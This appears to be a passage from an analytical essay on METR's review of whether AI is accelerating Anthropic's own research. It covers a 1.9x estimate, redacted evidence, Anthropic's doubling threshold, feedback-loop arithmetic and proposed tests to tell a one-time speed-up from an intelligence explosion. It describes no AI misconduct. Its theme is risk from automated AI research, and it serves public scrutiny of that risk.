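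The tests also favour tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report METR's warning that the acceleration may be limited to these "well-specified tasks" and may not extend to "messy" ones. Companies can train models on enormous numbers of well-specified tasks. Progress on messy tasks, such as deciding which research direction deserves a year of effort, could be much slower without the index showing it.

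METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. His second reason is serious if the acceleration is dangerous. But the public still had to take the most important parts of the case on trust while Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares.

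Mowshowitz suggests that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published part. That may be true, but METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's staff also disagreed among themselves on some points.

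According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The team's surprise counts in the estimate's favour, because it makes the result less likely to reflect what they hoped to find.

### A threshold set in advance

Anthropic's safety policy includes a written standard for what counts as a dramatic acceleration, which is rare in this subject. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Ajeya Cotra, 2026) describes the standard's two conditions. Progress in capabilities must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the automation of research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs, is the reason.

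In August Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This is close to the kind of dated, measurable claim that singularity forecasts have usually lacked, but it was still disputed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Markus Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the company also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

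In the papers for its share sale, Anthropic then wrote that it "may imminently meet" the standard. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, thinks the company has already met it. The interval is 1.5 to 2.8, so the pace could be above or below two. Anthropic could have avoided much of the argument by also specifying how certain it had to be and which index and baseline it would use.

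### Whether the loop can sustain itself

In September 2026, before METR published its assessment, Ramez Naam estimated that the feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain an explosion. He also saw no improvement in the results on a set of real research tasks from OpenAI. If he is right, rising scores elsewhere had not yet made models better at research.

Naam estimated the strength of the feedback loop, while METR estimated the pace of progress. Yudkowsky's measure of the feedback, *k*, relates the two estimates. If people keep making improvements at a steady rate and *k* is below 1, the pace settles at 1/(1 − *k*) times what it would be without the feedback.

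Naam's calculation puts *k* between 0.1 and 0.2, so AI should eventually make progress between 11% and 25% faster. METR's figures suggest a bigger effect. If AI has raised the pace from about 1.2 to 1.9 times the old one, a factor of about 1.6, then *k* is nearly 0.4. With the all-developer figure of 1.4 and the same 80% share for AI, *k* is a little over 0.2, close to Naam's upper value. Even a threefold acceleration would give a *k* of only about 0.5.

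On this reading, Naam probably underestimated the loop at Anthropic but was right that it falls well short of an explosion. This reading holds only if the pace has settled at 1.9. If *k* is above 1, the pace will instead keep climbing past 1.9, and a single measurement can't show which is happening.

A third possibility is that the pace of progress rises and then falls back. A powerful new tool speeds up research much as hiring many more people at once would, but the speedup fades if the tool stops improving researchers' work and ideas keep getting harder to find.

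An intelligence explosion would make AI improve faster and so lead to a finding like METR's, but so would a one-time speed-up. Suppose a doubled pace by late 2026 had a 90% chance if an explosion was coming and a 45% chance if it wasn't. Someone who had given an explosion a 10% chance should now give it 18%. The 90% and 45% figures are invented, but anyone who raises their estimate much further has to explain why a doubling would have been so unlikely without an explosion coming, given that the curves had already steepened in 2024 for other reasons.

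### What would tell a speed-up from an explosion

Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One year's average can't confirm that it is compounding. An average of 1.9 times the old rate could come from a steady pace, or from one that rose evenly from 1 in October 2025 to 2.8 a year later. The next twelve months will bring 1.9 years' worth of progress at the old rate if the pace is steady, or about 3.7 if it keeps rising at the same speed.

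With errors of the same relative size as in METR's estimate, a result of 3.7 would have an interval of about 2.9 to 5.5, which would barely avoid overlapping the present interval. Another year of data could therefore distinguish a steady pace from one that climbs this fast, but it could not reliably detect a slower climb.

Companies also keep adding staff and chips, which would speed up AI research even if AI did not contribute to it. The differences would be clearest if someone corrected for these additions.

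| Observation | One-time speed-up | Lasting feedback, *k* below 1 | Explosion, *k* above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace while staff and chips grow as before | Falls back towards the old pace | Settles at a higher level | Keeps rising |
| Pace if staff and chips stopped growing | Falls | Falls, but more slowly | Keeps rising |
| Effect of each new model on research | Little beyond the first gain | Real, but too small to sustain the loop | Large enough to speed up the next round |

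The last row is the easiest to test directly. A laboratory could give its newest model to some randomly chosen teams, leave the others with the previous one, and compare what they achieve over several months. By the economists' central figures, each extra point on the Epoch index would have to make research about 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself. Repeating the trial with every new model would show whether the gain per point was rising towards that level. The trials would slow the laboratory's progress somewhat, but the results would not depend on staff estimates of their own speed.

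Results from other companies would help identify the cause. If OpenAI and Google sped up equally and at the same time, despite using AI very differently in their research, a shared discovery about training would be a better explanation than self-improvement. Self-improvement would be more plausible if the companies that relied more heavily on AI gained more.

It would also matter which parts of the work AI took over. In October, METR did not find any case of an AI system discovering, by itself, a major improvement to one of the main stages of training that people then confirmed at full scale. A few such cases would show that machines can do the most important part of the job, but they would be evidence for an explosion only if the machines then found the next improvement at least as quickly.

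Obstacles to further progress would be evidence against an intelligence explosion. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress within twelve months, but its view of these limits changed several times as it learned more, and it was not confident in its conclusion. If progress slowed while Anthropic's staff kept getting better models and had as many chips as before, that would be strong evidence that returns to research effort were falling too fast for an explosion.

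McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish, within weeks, its own analysis of its speed of progress. That analysis will be most useful if it uses METR's index and baseline, because changing either one can make progress look faster or slower without any change in the models.
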